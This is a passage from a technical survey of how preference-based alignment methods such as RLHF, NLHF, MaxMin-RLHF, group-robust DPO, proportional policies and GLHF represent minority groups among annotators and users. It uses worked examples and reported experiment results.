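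The order of the groups is hard to interpret because a reward model that scores every answer about equally will match groups whose opinions are evenly spread, even if it has learned nothing about them. The same model will seem to represent a nearly unanimous group badly. The good match with Southerners may therefore reflect the spread of their answers more than any tendency of the models to favor their views.

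*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested reward models on full responses that varied in values and style, which is closer to how they are used in training. It found that the models consistently preferred secular, self-expressive values to traditional, security-minded ones. They also preferred long, formal and difficult text, and gave style more weight than values when the two conflicted. People who hold traditional values and like plain answers would be at a disadvantage on both counts, however many of them there are.

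Choosing better annotators might not fix this. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Meta's Llama differed consistently in values from those built on Google's Gemma. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. The preference models used in NLHF usually start from a pretrained language model too, so they may inherit similar biases. A policy that is unbeaten according to such a model may lose to another policy when people vote.

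### When the annotators are not the users

*Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines bias against African American Language in reward models, points out that little information is available about the annotators behind most reward datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list only 115 annotators for HH, an open dataset with 169,352 comparisons, so a group that made up 5% of the pool would have about six members. PRISM had 1,500 participants, but they all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built after their survey, has 3,603 annotators in five countries, and two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

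Suppose a group makes up 30% of users but only 5% of annotators. With g and r again standing for an unbeaten policy's win rates inside and outside the group, the guarantee covers annotators and promises only that

0.05g + 0.95r ≥ 0.5.

The win rate among users is 0.3g + 0.7r. If everyone in the group prefers the rival, g is 0, and the guarantee still holds if r is at least 0.526. The win rate among users can then be as low as 0.7 × 0.526, or about 0.37. More generally, if a group makes up a share a of annotators and a larger share u of users, a guaranteed win rate of one half among annotators guarantees only (1 − u)/(2(1 − a)) among users.

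The damage depends on how the remaining users divide. Take a prompt with two possible responses, x and y, where the whole group prefers y:

| Others preferring x | Annotators preferring x | Users preferring x |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 38% |
| 60% | 57% | 42% |
| 70% | 67% | 49% |
| 80% | 76% | 56% |

The policy gives x in every row, although most users want y in the first three. In the last row, a perfectly representative pool of annotators would make no difference. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) also note this limit of better sampling in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

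The mismatch also harms reward learning. With the rankings from the 60-40 example, this group would get its favourite response only if C made up more than 90% of the candidates, compared with more than 40% if the annotators were representative.

An unbeaten policy can also change abruptly when the mix of annotators shifts. In an invented example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers agree that Model 1 is best, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. If 51% of annotators speak English, the maximal lottery always chooses Model 1. If 49% do, it chooses Model 1 and Model 3 just under half the time each, and Model 2 about 1% of the time. Recruiting two more Spanish speakers per hundred annotators would therefore change about half of the answers.

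Developers who know the annotators' groups can correct for the mismatch by giving some comparisons more weight. Petrova and colleagues did this with census data for the US and UK. In the case above, each comparison from the underrepresented group would have to count about eight times as much as one from anyone else. This makes the estimates noisier, so 10,000 weighted comparisons would be about as informative as 4,300 from a representative pool. Weighting would also amplify any peculiarities of the few group members who took part. If they were all young and fluent in English, developers would still learn little from the weighted data about the group's older members or those who speak another language. Developers also can't reweight for a difference that nobody has recorded, such as a preference for short answers.

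## Do worst-group objectives protect the minority?

Reweighting can make a group count in proportion to its share of users, but a minority that counts in full proportion can still lose every comparison. Worst-group objectives drop proportion altogether. If U_g(π) is the average utility that policy π gives to members of group g, the aim is

max over π of [ min over g of U_g(π) ].

A worst-group objective takes the minimum over groups of people, whereas NLHF takes it over rival policies. Population shares don't appear in the worst-group formula, so a group with 1% of users counts as much as a group with the other 99%.

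### The 60-40 example

Both groups prefer B to C, so the best worst-group policy never answers C. Suppose it answers A with probability a and B otherwise. The larger group's utility is then 0.6 + 0.4a and the smaller group's is 1 − a. These are equal at a = 2/7, where each group gets 5/7 (about 0.71). A higher a would hurt the smaller group and a lower a would hurt the larger one, so a = 2/7 is optimal.

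The minority does much better under the worst-group objective than under the unbeaten policy, which gives it nothing. But it does worse than under a policy that always answers B, which is what reward learning produces when annotators see the three responses equally often. Always answering B gives the 40% minority a utility of 1 and the 60% majority only 0.6. The majority is then the worst-off group, so optimizing the objective raises the majority's utility by lowering the minority's.

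The reference policy matters much less here than for NLHF. With the same KL penalty (τ = 0.1) and the same three reference policies, the worst-group policy outputs A about 29% of the time and B about 71% in every case. If the reference policy favours A, the smaller group starts further behind, and the objective puts more weight on it until the two groups are equally well off.

### Comparing utilities between groups

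The answer of 2/7 depends on the two groups' utilities being on the same scale. Halving the larger group's utilities would raise A's probability from 29% to 58%, even though nobody's ranking would change. If the smaller group's utilities were halved instead, the policy would always give B.

Comparisons can't establish which scale is right. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry fit determines each group's rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between groups. Adding 0.4 to all of the larger group's utilities wouldn't change any comparison, but the worst-group policy would then always give B. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known text features, with limits on the weights. That assumption is enough to define a common scale, but it doesn't show that the scale is fair.

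Unreliable choices also distort the scale. If the larger group's annotators hurried and their choices were only half as sensitive to utility, their fitted rewards would shrink by half. With each group's worst response set to zero, the majority would then look badly off, and A would again rise to 58%.

A common remedy is to score each person's best response 1 and their worst 0, as the example already does, but the result then depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose someone adds a response D that the larger group likes no better than C and the smaller group puts as far below A as A is below B. On the new scale, the smaller group values A at 0.5, and the policy gives A 44% of the time, although it never gives D.

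Developers could use win rates within each group instead of utilities. In the example, the policy that maximises the lowest win rate in any group against any rival gives A and B equally often. Each group then prefers that policy's response to its own favourite in a quarter of comparisons. This method needs no utility scale, but it ignores that B is nearly as good as A for the larger group.

### MaxMin-RLHF

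Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took the worst-group idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory and built a training method on it. The method needs to know which annotator made each comparison, but not which group the annotator belongs to. It infers the groups as follows:

1. Start with one reward model for each group, having decided how many groups there are.
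2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that person's choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

At each step of policy training, the method calculates the policy's average reward under every reward model and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty. If this makes another group's average the lowest, the next update targets that one instead.

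Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small and already old language model. In the simulated data, 80% of annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin produced short, positive ones. The two preferences are compatible, so the test shows that a single reward model can overlook a minority even when nobody would have to give anything up. It provides little evidence about conflicts such as the one between A and B.

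A second set of tests used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and annotators simulated by GPT-4. Single reward models became steadily worse at predicting the smaller group's choices as the groups became more unequal:

| Annotators in larger group per annotator in smaller | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
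| 10 | 72% | 42% |

At a ratio of ten to one, the reward model was wrong about the minority more often than it was right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The clustering worked well here. With 60 simulated annotators in training, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. They did this for three pairs of groups. The figures below are for whichever group in the pair did worse:

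| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, groups ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large, but the middle row is the fairer comparison because the MaxMin runs seem to have used equal numbers of annotators from each group. There the advantage is between one and six points on only 50 test prompts, and chance could easily produce differences of that size.

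### When the worst-off group is small

A group's size doesn't affect how much its reward counts when MaxMin trains the policy, but it does affect how accurate the group's reward model is. Each reward model is fitted only to its own group's comparisons, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. Other things being equal, the reward model for a group that supplies 1% of the data has an error about ten times as large as that of a model fitted to all of it. The policy may then be optimized for a badly wrong estimate of what the group wants.

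Mukherjee and colleagues reran the film review test with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin brought the two groups close to parity only once the minority reached about 20%. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the worst-group objective but changes the reward models. All groups share a layer that extracts a few common traits, such as brevity, and each group has its own small set of weights on those traits. Everyone's comparisons train the shared layer, so a small group's own data only have to determine its weights.

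The comparison used film reviews and answers to school mathematics problems. The groups were simulated, and the methods had access to group membership. The scores measure how well the policy satisfied the minority. A policy trained on the minority's true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
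|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is tiny. On mathematics, MaxMin did better than sharing when the minority's share was 15% or 20%, perhaps because the group had enough data of its own and the shared layer hurt performance. MaxMin's mathematics score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority had five times as much data, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

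The simulated groups suited the new method. In the review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted a mixture of short and positive ones, so their preferences overlapped. A minority whose preferences have little in common with anyone else's would gain less from the method, even though it is the most at risk from a majority vote.

Finding out which group is worst off also takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method in which the number of comparisons needed for this step grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and the next. If the gap is half as large, the guarantee requires 16 times as many comparisons.

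### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group idea to DPO. (The paper abbreviates its method to GRPO, which usually refers to an unrelated reinforcement learning method.) Each comparison has a group label, and each group has a weight. When the algorithm draws a comparison, it multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on that comparison, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. It updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight, so groups that the model has been predicting badly get increasing influence. The algorithm also corrects for group size so that groups with few comparisons aren't at a disadvantage.

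The method adds the group label to the prompt, so the policy is conditioned on the group. In the 60-40 example, it could give A to the larger group and B to the smaller one, and neither would have to compromise. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the policy can take any form, the robust version of the KL-penalised objective has the same solution as the ordinary one. The weights matter only because a real model has limited capacity and data, and they determine whose preferences it learns best.

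In tests on synthetic data with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well. The method's advantage was much larger when the groups also differed in what they chose.

The main test with real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of international survey questions, and Gemma 2B, a small open model. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions each. Averaged over five runs, a robust version of a method related to DPO improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between the best and the worst. It did so by giving more weight to two countries that the model had handled badly before this training stage. If the paper numbers the countries in the order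 it lists them, those two were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so the worst-off group need not be the smallest.

For each question and country, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected response was a random other answer. This turned every country into a unanimous group. A Nigerian who held a minority opinion in Nigeria had no influence on the training, however much weight Nigeria received.

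### Is the group with the largest loss the one that needs help?

DPO's loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how well it serves the group. A group whose members disagree with each other is hard to predict under any policy. Suppose the policy can't see who is asking, and 55% of one group prefer x to y while 90% of a second, equally large group prefer y. Overall, about two thirds of people prefer y. Equal scores for x and y give both groups a loss of 0.69. Raising y's score would help the second group but increase the first group's loss, so the worst-group objective leaves the scores equal. The policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds between x and y, even though the first group is almost evenly split. The same happens whenever two groups have opposite majorities on a pair of responses, whatever the groups' sizes.

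Using rewards instead of losses doesn't entirely avoid this. Mukherjee and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out across responses. This can't hold for arbitrary rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy. A group's ideal policy is spread out when its fitted rewards are nearly equal across responses, which can happen because its members don't mind which response they get or because they chose carelessly.

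One reply is to subtract from each group's loss the smallest loss any policy could achieve for that group, so that a group gets no extra weight for being unpredictable. This requires estimating that smallest loss, which is hard for a small group.

In the 60-40 example, measuring loss happens to help the minority. If the policy can't see the group label and annotators compare all three responses, minimising the worst group's loss ranks B above A and A above C. With a weak KL penalty, the policy then gives B nearly every time. This holds as long as C appears among the candidates at all, whereas under ordinary reward learning C had to make up more than a fifth of them. It also holds if the smaller group is only 1% of the population, and everyone else then gets their second choice because of that group.

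### What happens to everyone else?

Helping the worst-off group can lower average utility. In the 60-40 example, the average is 0.76 under a policy that always gives B and 0.71 under the worst-group policy. The loss can be much larger. Suppose 99% of people value y at 1 and x at 0.2, while the remaining 1% value y at 0.1 and x at 0.2. The worst-group policy always gives x. Compared with always giving y, this raises utility by 0.1 for each person in the 1% and lowers average utility from 0.99 to 0.2.

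Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and propose a compromise that minimises

(1 − χ) · (average loss) + χ · (worst group's loss),

where χ is a number between 0 and 1. They leave open how to choose it. The same formula applied to utilities in the 60-40 example shows why this could be awkward. For any χ below about 0.29, the policy always gives B. For any higher χ, it gives A 29% of the time, exactly as if only the worst-off group mattered. A developer who turned up χ gradually would see no change at all, then a sudden jump.

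The objective also guarantees nothing to groups above the minimum. If the 60-40 example had a third group, 5% of the population, whose members value every response at 0.3, no policy could raise the minimum above 0.3. Every policy that gives the other two groups at least 0.3 would then be equally good under the objective. These policies could give A anywhere from 0% to 70% of the time, and the utility of the group that dislikes A could be anything from 0.3 to 1. With a KL penalty and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, the best policy would be the reference policy, so adding the third group would stop training from helping anyone.

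A rule that raises the worst-off group first, then the second worst-off, and so on, would fix this case, but it would still require utilities on a common scale.

Welfare floors are another way to limit the influence of the worst-off group. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that maximises the welfare of a target population, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, while ensuring that each protected group's welfare reaches a specified minimum. The method learns from existing comparisons, with separate feedback from the population and the protected groups, and assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features.

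In the 60-40 example, always giving B has the highest average utility and gives the smaller group everything it wants, so a floor for that group changes nothing. A floor of 0.7 for both groups would make the policy give A a quarter of the time or slightly more, and the average would be 0.72 at best. A floor of 0.75 for both is impossible, because the most that both can have is 5/7. Once a group reaches its floor, it gets no extra priority, so a group that can never be fully satisfied can't dominate training as long as its floor is achievable. But someone has to choose the floors, and a floor of 0.7 is meaningful only if the developer knows what a utility of 0.7 is like for the people in that group.

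### Protecting groups that nobody has named

All of these guarantees cover only the groups on the developer's list. In the earlier case, 60% of people value only x and the other 40% value only y. If the developer lists these two camps as the groups, the worst-group policy gives each response half the time. If the developer instead lists men and women, and both camps have the same mix of men and women, the two listed groups always have equal utility. The policy then always gives x, and the 40% never get the response they value.

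Listing more characteristics soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, so even the Community Alignment dataset, with 3,603 annotators, would have only three or four per combination on average. MaxMin's clustering needs no list, but the developer must still choose the number of clusters, and the clustering may merge a small group into a larger one.

A guarantee can do without groups altogether. Take everyone's losses, pick out the worst tenth, and calculate the average loss within that tenth. This quantity is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population must have an average loss no higher than this. The proof takes two steps:

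1. A group with share p can't have a higher average loss than the worst-off share p of the population.
2. If p is at least α, the average over the worst-off share p can't be higher than the average over the worst-off share α, because widening the set only adds people who are doing less badly.

Keeping the CVaR at level α low therefore protects every group whose share of the population is at least α, including groups that nobody has thought of. The bound weakens in proportion for smaller groups. If losses can't be negative and α is 10%, a group of 2% could have an average loss five times as high as the bound. In the 60-40 example, maximising the average utility of the worst-off tenth gives the same policy as before, with A at 29% and B at 71%, and the developer doesn't need to know that there are two groups.

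But mistakes also produce large losses, and a single comparison doesn't show whether the annotator clicked by accident or sincerely holds a minority view. Suppose annotators compare a right and a wrong answer to a factual question, and 5% of them click on the wrong one by accident. If the reward model scores the right answer higher, those 5% of comparisons have the largest losses and make up half of the worst tenth. Minimising the average loss in the worst tenth then gives the two answers equal scores, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the right one.

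Averaging each person's losses before selecting the worst tenth would help, because mistakes are spread across everyone while real disagreement is concentrated in particular people. If everyone makes 50 comparisons and gets 5% of them wrong by accident, fewer than one person in a thousand will make ten or more mistakes. Someone who disagrees with the majority on three prompts in ten will differ from it on about 16 of the 50. This requires developers to record who made each comparison, but no one has to state their age, religion or politics.

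### Robust to what?

Many methods described as robust protect against changes in the data and have nothing to do with people's welfare, but the two aims sometimes coincide. Ramesh and colleagues note that minimising the worst group's loss is the same as minimising the worst loss over all possible mixtures of the groups' data. If a group makes up 5% of annotators but 30% of users, the bound on loss still holds, because it covers every mixture. The bound doesn't help if the few group members who annotated are unlike the rest of the group.

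Protecting a minority can conflict with resisting labelling errors. A method may resist these errors by giving less weight to choices that look improbable given everyone else's. A minority's choices also look improbable by this measure, so making training more robust to errors could filter out the minority. A "robust" version of DPO may therefore give dissenting choices more or less weight, depending on what it is meant to be robust to.

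*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies tail measures such as CVaR to NLHF. It argues that NLHF can't distinguish a broadly acceptable response from one that part of the population strongly prefers and another part strongly dislikes. But the version it mainly studies measures risk over rival responses. A response's score gives extra weight to the rivals against which it does worst, and the win rates used are already averages over people.

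This version can't help the 40% in the 60-40 example. If both players always answer A, the rival's responses have no variation to be cautious about, so always answering A is still an equilibrium without a KL penalty.

Horwitz and colleagues trained models for safety, using an AI judge for preferences and a separate model to score harm. They measured how often a model's answer was both preferred and safer than an opponent's on the worst eighth of prompts. When the prompts were chosen at random, the rate was 27% for a standard version and 37% for the best risk-sensitive one. The test had only 100 prompts, so the worst eighth was about a dozen, and the reported spread around each figure was about ten points. Because the worst eighth consists of difficult prompts, a policy could do well on it while the same people lost on prompt after prompt. The framework allows for risk over annotators, but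 where the experiments tested protection for groups, the groups were levels of harm.

### How many comparisons does each person need to make?

Anonymous win rates can't identify who is worst off. Halpern and colleagues report two results on this problem, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, for populations whose utilities are weighted sums of features. With one comparison per annotator, no amount of data is enough to determine which of two responses is better under an egalitarian objective. Two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild structural conditions, to determine how preferences are distributed across the population, and developers can then optimise any measure of social welfare.

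If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as an evenly divided one, but a second comparison from each person can make them distinguishable. Suppose indifferent people pick at random, while divided people choose their own side's response 90% of the time. If each person sees the same pair twice, indifferent people give the same answer both times in 50% of cases and divided people in 82%. In the theoretical results, the two comparisons can involve different pairs of responses, because a person's choice in one carries information about the weights that influence their choice in the other.

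Other kinds of question can supply the missing information. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which asking people to pick the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, recovers almost everything about the distribution of preferences, again under structural conditions. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

The easiest step for developers is to keep the annotator's identifier with each comparison, since many annotators already make more than one. A dataset released without identifiers is no more useful for this purpose than one in which each person answered once. Even with identifiers, the comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's utility.

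## Can a policy give every group its due?

Worst-group objectives need utilities on a common scale, which preference comparisons can't provide. Proportional policies avoid this need by giving each group's favourite response roughly in proportion to the group's share of the population. Group-conditioned policies can also avoid it, because they can answer the same prompt differently for different users. Developers can therefore ask for a policy that is unbeaten within every group as well as overall.

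### Probabilities in proportion to support

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a near-tie between two responses, where 50.1% of people prefer the first and 49.9% prefer the second. Without a KL penalty, standard reward learning and NLHF both give the first response every time. If one person in 500 switched from the first response to the second, both methods would give the second every time.

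Their remedy is an axiom they call population-proportional alignment. Let w(y) be the share of people who rank response y first. The axiom requires

π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y,

where α is greater than zero and may depend on the population. If α is 0.5, a group of 30% gets its favourite at least 15% of the time. If α is 1, every group gets its favourite exactly as often as its share.

A simple lottery achieves α = 1: pick a person at random and give that person's favourite. But this requires everyone's first choice, and pairwise win rates don't determine first choices. Take two populations choosing among x, y and z:

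| Population | Rankings |
|---|---|
| First | One third x, y, z; one third y, x, z; one third z, x, y |
| Second | Two thirds x, y, z; one third z, y, x |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer x to y, two thirds prefer x to z, and two thirds prefer y to z. But y is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

The win rates do limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to each alternative, so their share can't exceed y's support in its worst contest:

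u(y) = min over z ≠ y of P(y ≻ z).

Kim and colleagues set each response's probability, π(y), to its upper bound u(y) divided by the sum of all the bounds. In both populations above, the bounds for x, y and z are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy gives x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. α is therefore 0.75 in both. In general, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the bounds, which developers can calculate from their own data.

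In the 60-40 example, A's bound is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. C's is zero because nobody prefers it to B. The bounds add up to 1, so the policy is exactly proportional and gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. The smaller group's utility is 0.4, compared with 0 under the unbeaten policy and 0.71 under the worst-group policy. The larger group's utility is 0.84, and the average is 0.66. B's share changes in proportion to the smaller group's size, with no jump at one half, so if that group shrank to 10% of the population, B would appear 10% of the time.

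### What proportionality gives up

No method can satisfy this axiom and also choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Suppose A and B are the only responses, and 60% of people prefer A. A method that chooses Condorcet winners must always give A, so B has zero probability even though 40% of people rank it first. This violates the axiom for every positive α.

A proportional policy can therefore lose a majority comparison, but only narrowly when there are two possible responses. In the 60-40 example, a rival that always gives A wins 54% of comparisons against the proportional policy, counting ties as half a win. The worst case for two responses is a 75-25 split, where the rival wins 56%.

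Developers can also choose a point between the two goals. Kim and colleagues multiply each bound u(y) by exp(κ·u(y)) before rescaling, where κ is zero or more. At κ = 0 this is the proportional policy. As κ grows, probability moves to the response with the highest bound, which is the Simpson-Kramer winner and also the Condorcet winner if one exists. In the 60-40 example, the policy with κ = 5 chooses A 80% of the time.

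The proportional policy also limits what a group can gain by lying. Suppose three groups of almost equal size each have their own favourite response and are indifferent between the other two, and the first group is slightly the largest. NLHF always gives the first group's favourite. If the third group falsely claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, it creates a majority cycle, and the closer the groups are in size, the closer NLHF comes to always giving the third group's favourite. Under the proportional policy, the same lie raises the probability of giving the third group's favourite only from about 33% to about 38%.

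In a cycle, the unbeaten policy can also make a response less likely because people have come to like it more. If a improves its margin over b, probability moves to c. Under the proportional rule, moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.

### Films and language models

Kim and colleagues tested the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens ratings data. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and measured how often people preferred the policy's film to one chosen at random:

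| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning (RLHF) | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional policy | 0.599 | 0.487 |

An α of 0.487 means that a film ranked first by 10% of people appeared at least 4.9% of the time. But the proportional policy had a much lower win rate against a random film than the other methods did. A random film would score 50%, so the policy kept only about a third of the improvement that the other methods achieved. The measure favours reward learning, because this win rate is the Borda score that reward learning maximises, but most people would still notice a drop from 78% to 60%.

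The language-model tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared the proportional method with DPO. One test used ten versions of a question about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The other two used a public set of 52,000 instructions and two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. In one, one group wanted answers suited to a primary school pupil and the other wanted answers suited to a doctoral student. In the second, the groups differed over whether the style should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses for each group and classified the trained model's output.

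| Test | Win rate: proportional | Win rate: DPO | α: proportional | α: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.616 | 0.857 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.501 | 0.379 |

The improvement on expertise is tiny. If the 20% were the group that did worse, their kind of answer appeared about 2.9% of the time instead of 2.6%. Kim and colleagues say noise in GPT-4.1's classifications blurred the differences on these two tests. That can't explain the colour test, where they read the probabilities directly from the model. In simulations with rankings generated the same way, the exact rule guaranteed an average α of 0.34 with 20 responses, so training probably lost much of the proportionality that the rule would have provided with ten responses.

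The number of possible responses is a larger problem for language models. If every comparison splits evenly, no method can tell the responses apart by their win rates, so the safest policy gives each of M responses with probability 1/M. But half the population might rank one response first while the other half ranks it last. The first half would then get its favourite only 1/M of the time, which makes α equal to 2/M. No method that uses only these win rates can guarantee a higher α for every population.

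Paraphrases make this a practical concern. If ten wordings of the same answer replace A in the 60-40 example, and people choose among them at random, each wording's worst contest is an even split with another wording. Each wording's bound is therefore 0.5, and B's probability falls from 40% to 7%. If B has ten wordings and A has one, A's probability falls to 13%. A developer would need to group responses by content before applying the rule, and whoever decides which responses count as the same answer would then influence every group's share.

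### Ensembles of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with several weighted reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The ensemble's error is the average squared difference between the two shares. Training needs no group labels or annotator identifiers, but it needs several people's votes on each pair.

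In the 60-40 example, the only combination of rankings that fits the data perfectly gives A, B, C a weight of 0.6 and B, C, A a weight of 0.4. Developers can train one policy on the reward model for each ranking, then choose between the policies at random for each request, using those weights. This gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, as the proportional policy does. Developers could also show users several answers or let them pick the policy that suits them.

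Perfect calibration doesn't always produce proportional answers. In the first of the two populations with identical win rates, an ensemble could use the second population's rankings and match every win rate, but never give y, the favourite of a third of the first population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't guarantee accurate shares for choices among three or more responses.

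The number of reward models needed for an error of ε has been proved to grow only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. But the average error can be small even when the ensemble leaves out a minority. Omitting a 5% group adds at most 0.0025 to the error of an otherwise perfect ensemble.

Another of their theorems lets developers remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, to keep out extreme views. If they start from perfect calibration and remove every reward model that disagrees with people more than 11 times as often as the best possible one, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.01. If the smaller group in the 60-40 example were instead less than a twelfth of the population, this would remove its reward model. The test measures how uncommon a view is, so it can also remove views that are not extreme.

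Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models on each of four datasets, fitting each new model to the errors left by the earlier ones. Two to four models were enough to match the votes on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one response over the other, and the improvement tapered off at about six. The single-model benchmark is fairly easy to beat, because such a model can't represent a 60-40 split. One of the four datasets used scores from AI models instead of human votes.

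### The trouble with a lottery

In the 60-40 example, the proportional policy gives the smaller group its last choice 60% of the time. The larger group gets its second choice 40% of the time, even though it could have had its favourite every time. Someone who asks the same question twice may get two incompatible answers. This hardly matters for a story or a recipe, but it could confuse someone seeking advice about a bereavement or a religious duty.

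A lottery over favourites can also miss a good compromise. Suppose half of the population values x at 1 and y at 0, the other half values y at 1 and x at 0, and everyone values z at 0.9. An exactly proportional policy gives x and y half the time each and never gives z, for an average utility of 0.5. The bounds used by Kim and colleagues happen to help here. Every contest is tied, so each response gets a third of the probability and the average rises to 0.63, but always giving z would achieve 0.9. Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

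Proportionality also doesn't distinguish differences of taste from mistakes. If 5% of annotators prefer the wrong answer to a factual question with two candidate answers, a proportional policy gives that answer to 5% of all users, including some who know better.

The lottery looks better over many prompts. A person who belonged to the smaller group on 100 prompts like this one would get their favourite about 40 times, whereas under the unbeaten policy they would never get it. Whether people have a moral claim to such a share is a separate question. Much of the disappointment is avoidable if the model knows who is asking, because it could then give A to the larger group and B to the smaller one, and everyone would get their favourite.

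### Unbeaten inside every group

Brodkey and colleagues developed groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), a method that uses this information. Developers list the groups in advance, and the groups can overlap. The policy may base its answer on which groups a user belongs to.

The method aims to make the policy hard to beat within each group. For a group g, let M_g(q, π) be the share of comparisons that a rival q wins against π among the group's members, minus the share it loses. The policy's exploitability on that group is

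max over q of M_g(q, π),

where each rival q is a single lottery that treats every member alike. Any KL limit applies to the rivals as well as the policy. If the exploitability is zero or less, no such rival beats the policy within the group.

Suppose the list includes the two groups in the 60-40 example. The policy that gives each group its favourite has an exploitability of zero on both. Its exploitability on the whole population is −0.4, because the strongest single lottery against it, always giving A, ties in the larger group and loses every comparison in the smaller one.

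As with worst-group objectives, the guarantee covers only the listed groups, so people whose preferences are in the minority within their group may still lose every comparison. If 60% of each listed group prefers A and 40% prefers B, the policy will always give A, just as NLHF does.

If individual choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the limit on average utility loss that NLHF guarantees for the whole population also holds within every listed group. Each group's loss is measured against the best single lottery for that group. This guarantee is stronger than that of Group Robust Preference Optimization, which only limits the largest training loss.

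### One answer for someone in several groups

If the groups didn't overlap, developers could run NLHF once for each. Overlap makes this harder because a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to three groups but receives one answer.

A policy that was unbeaten within every combination of memberships would also be unbeaten within every group, because each group is made up of such combinations. The difficulty is the amount of data, as K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations. GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group, and learns from one user at a time:

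1. It averages the lotteries of the user's groups according to their weights.
2. It draws a response from this average and asks the user to compare it with another response chosen at random.
3. For each of the user's groups, it shifts the lottery towards the winner and away from the loser.
4. It raises a group's weight if the group's own lottery would have done better than the average on that comparison, and lowers it otherwise.

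The final policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds.

The proof of the guarantee has two parts. First, no group's lottery can beat the policy by much for long, because a group whose lottery kept beating the answers its members received would keep gaining weight until those answers came mostly from its own lottery. Second, the shifts in step 3 ensure that no fixed rival can beat the group's lottery by much. Together, these two facts limit how far any rival can beat the policy within the group.

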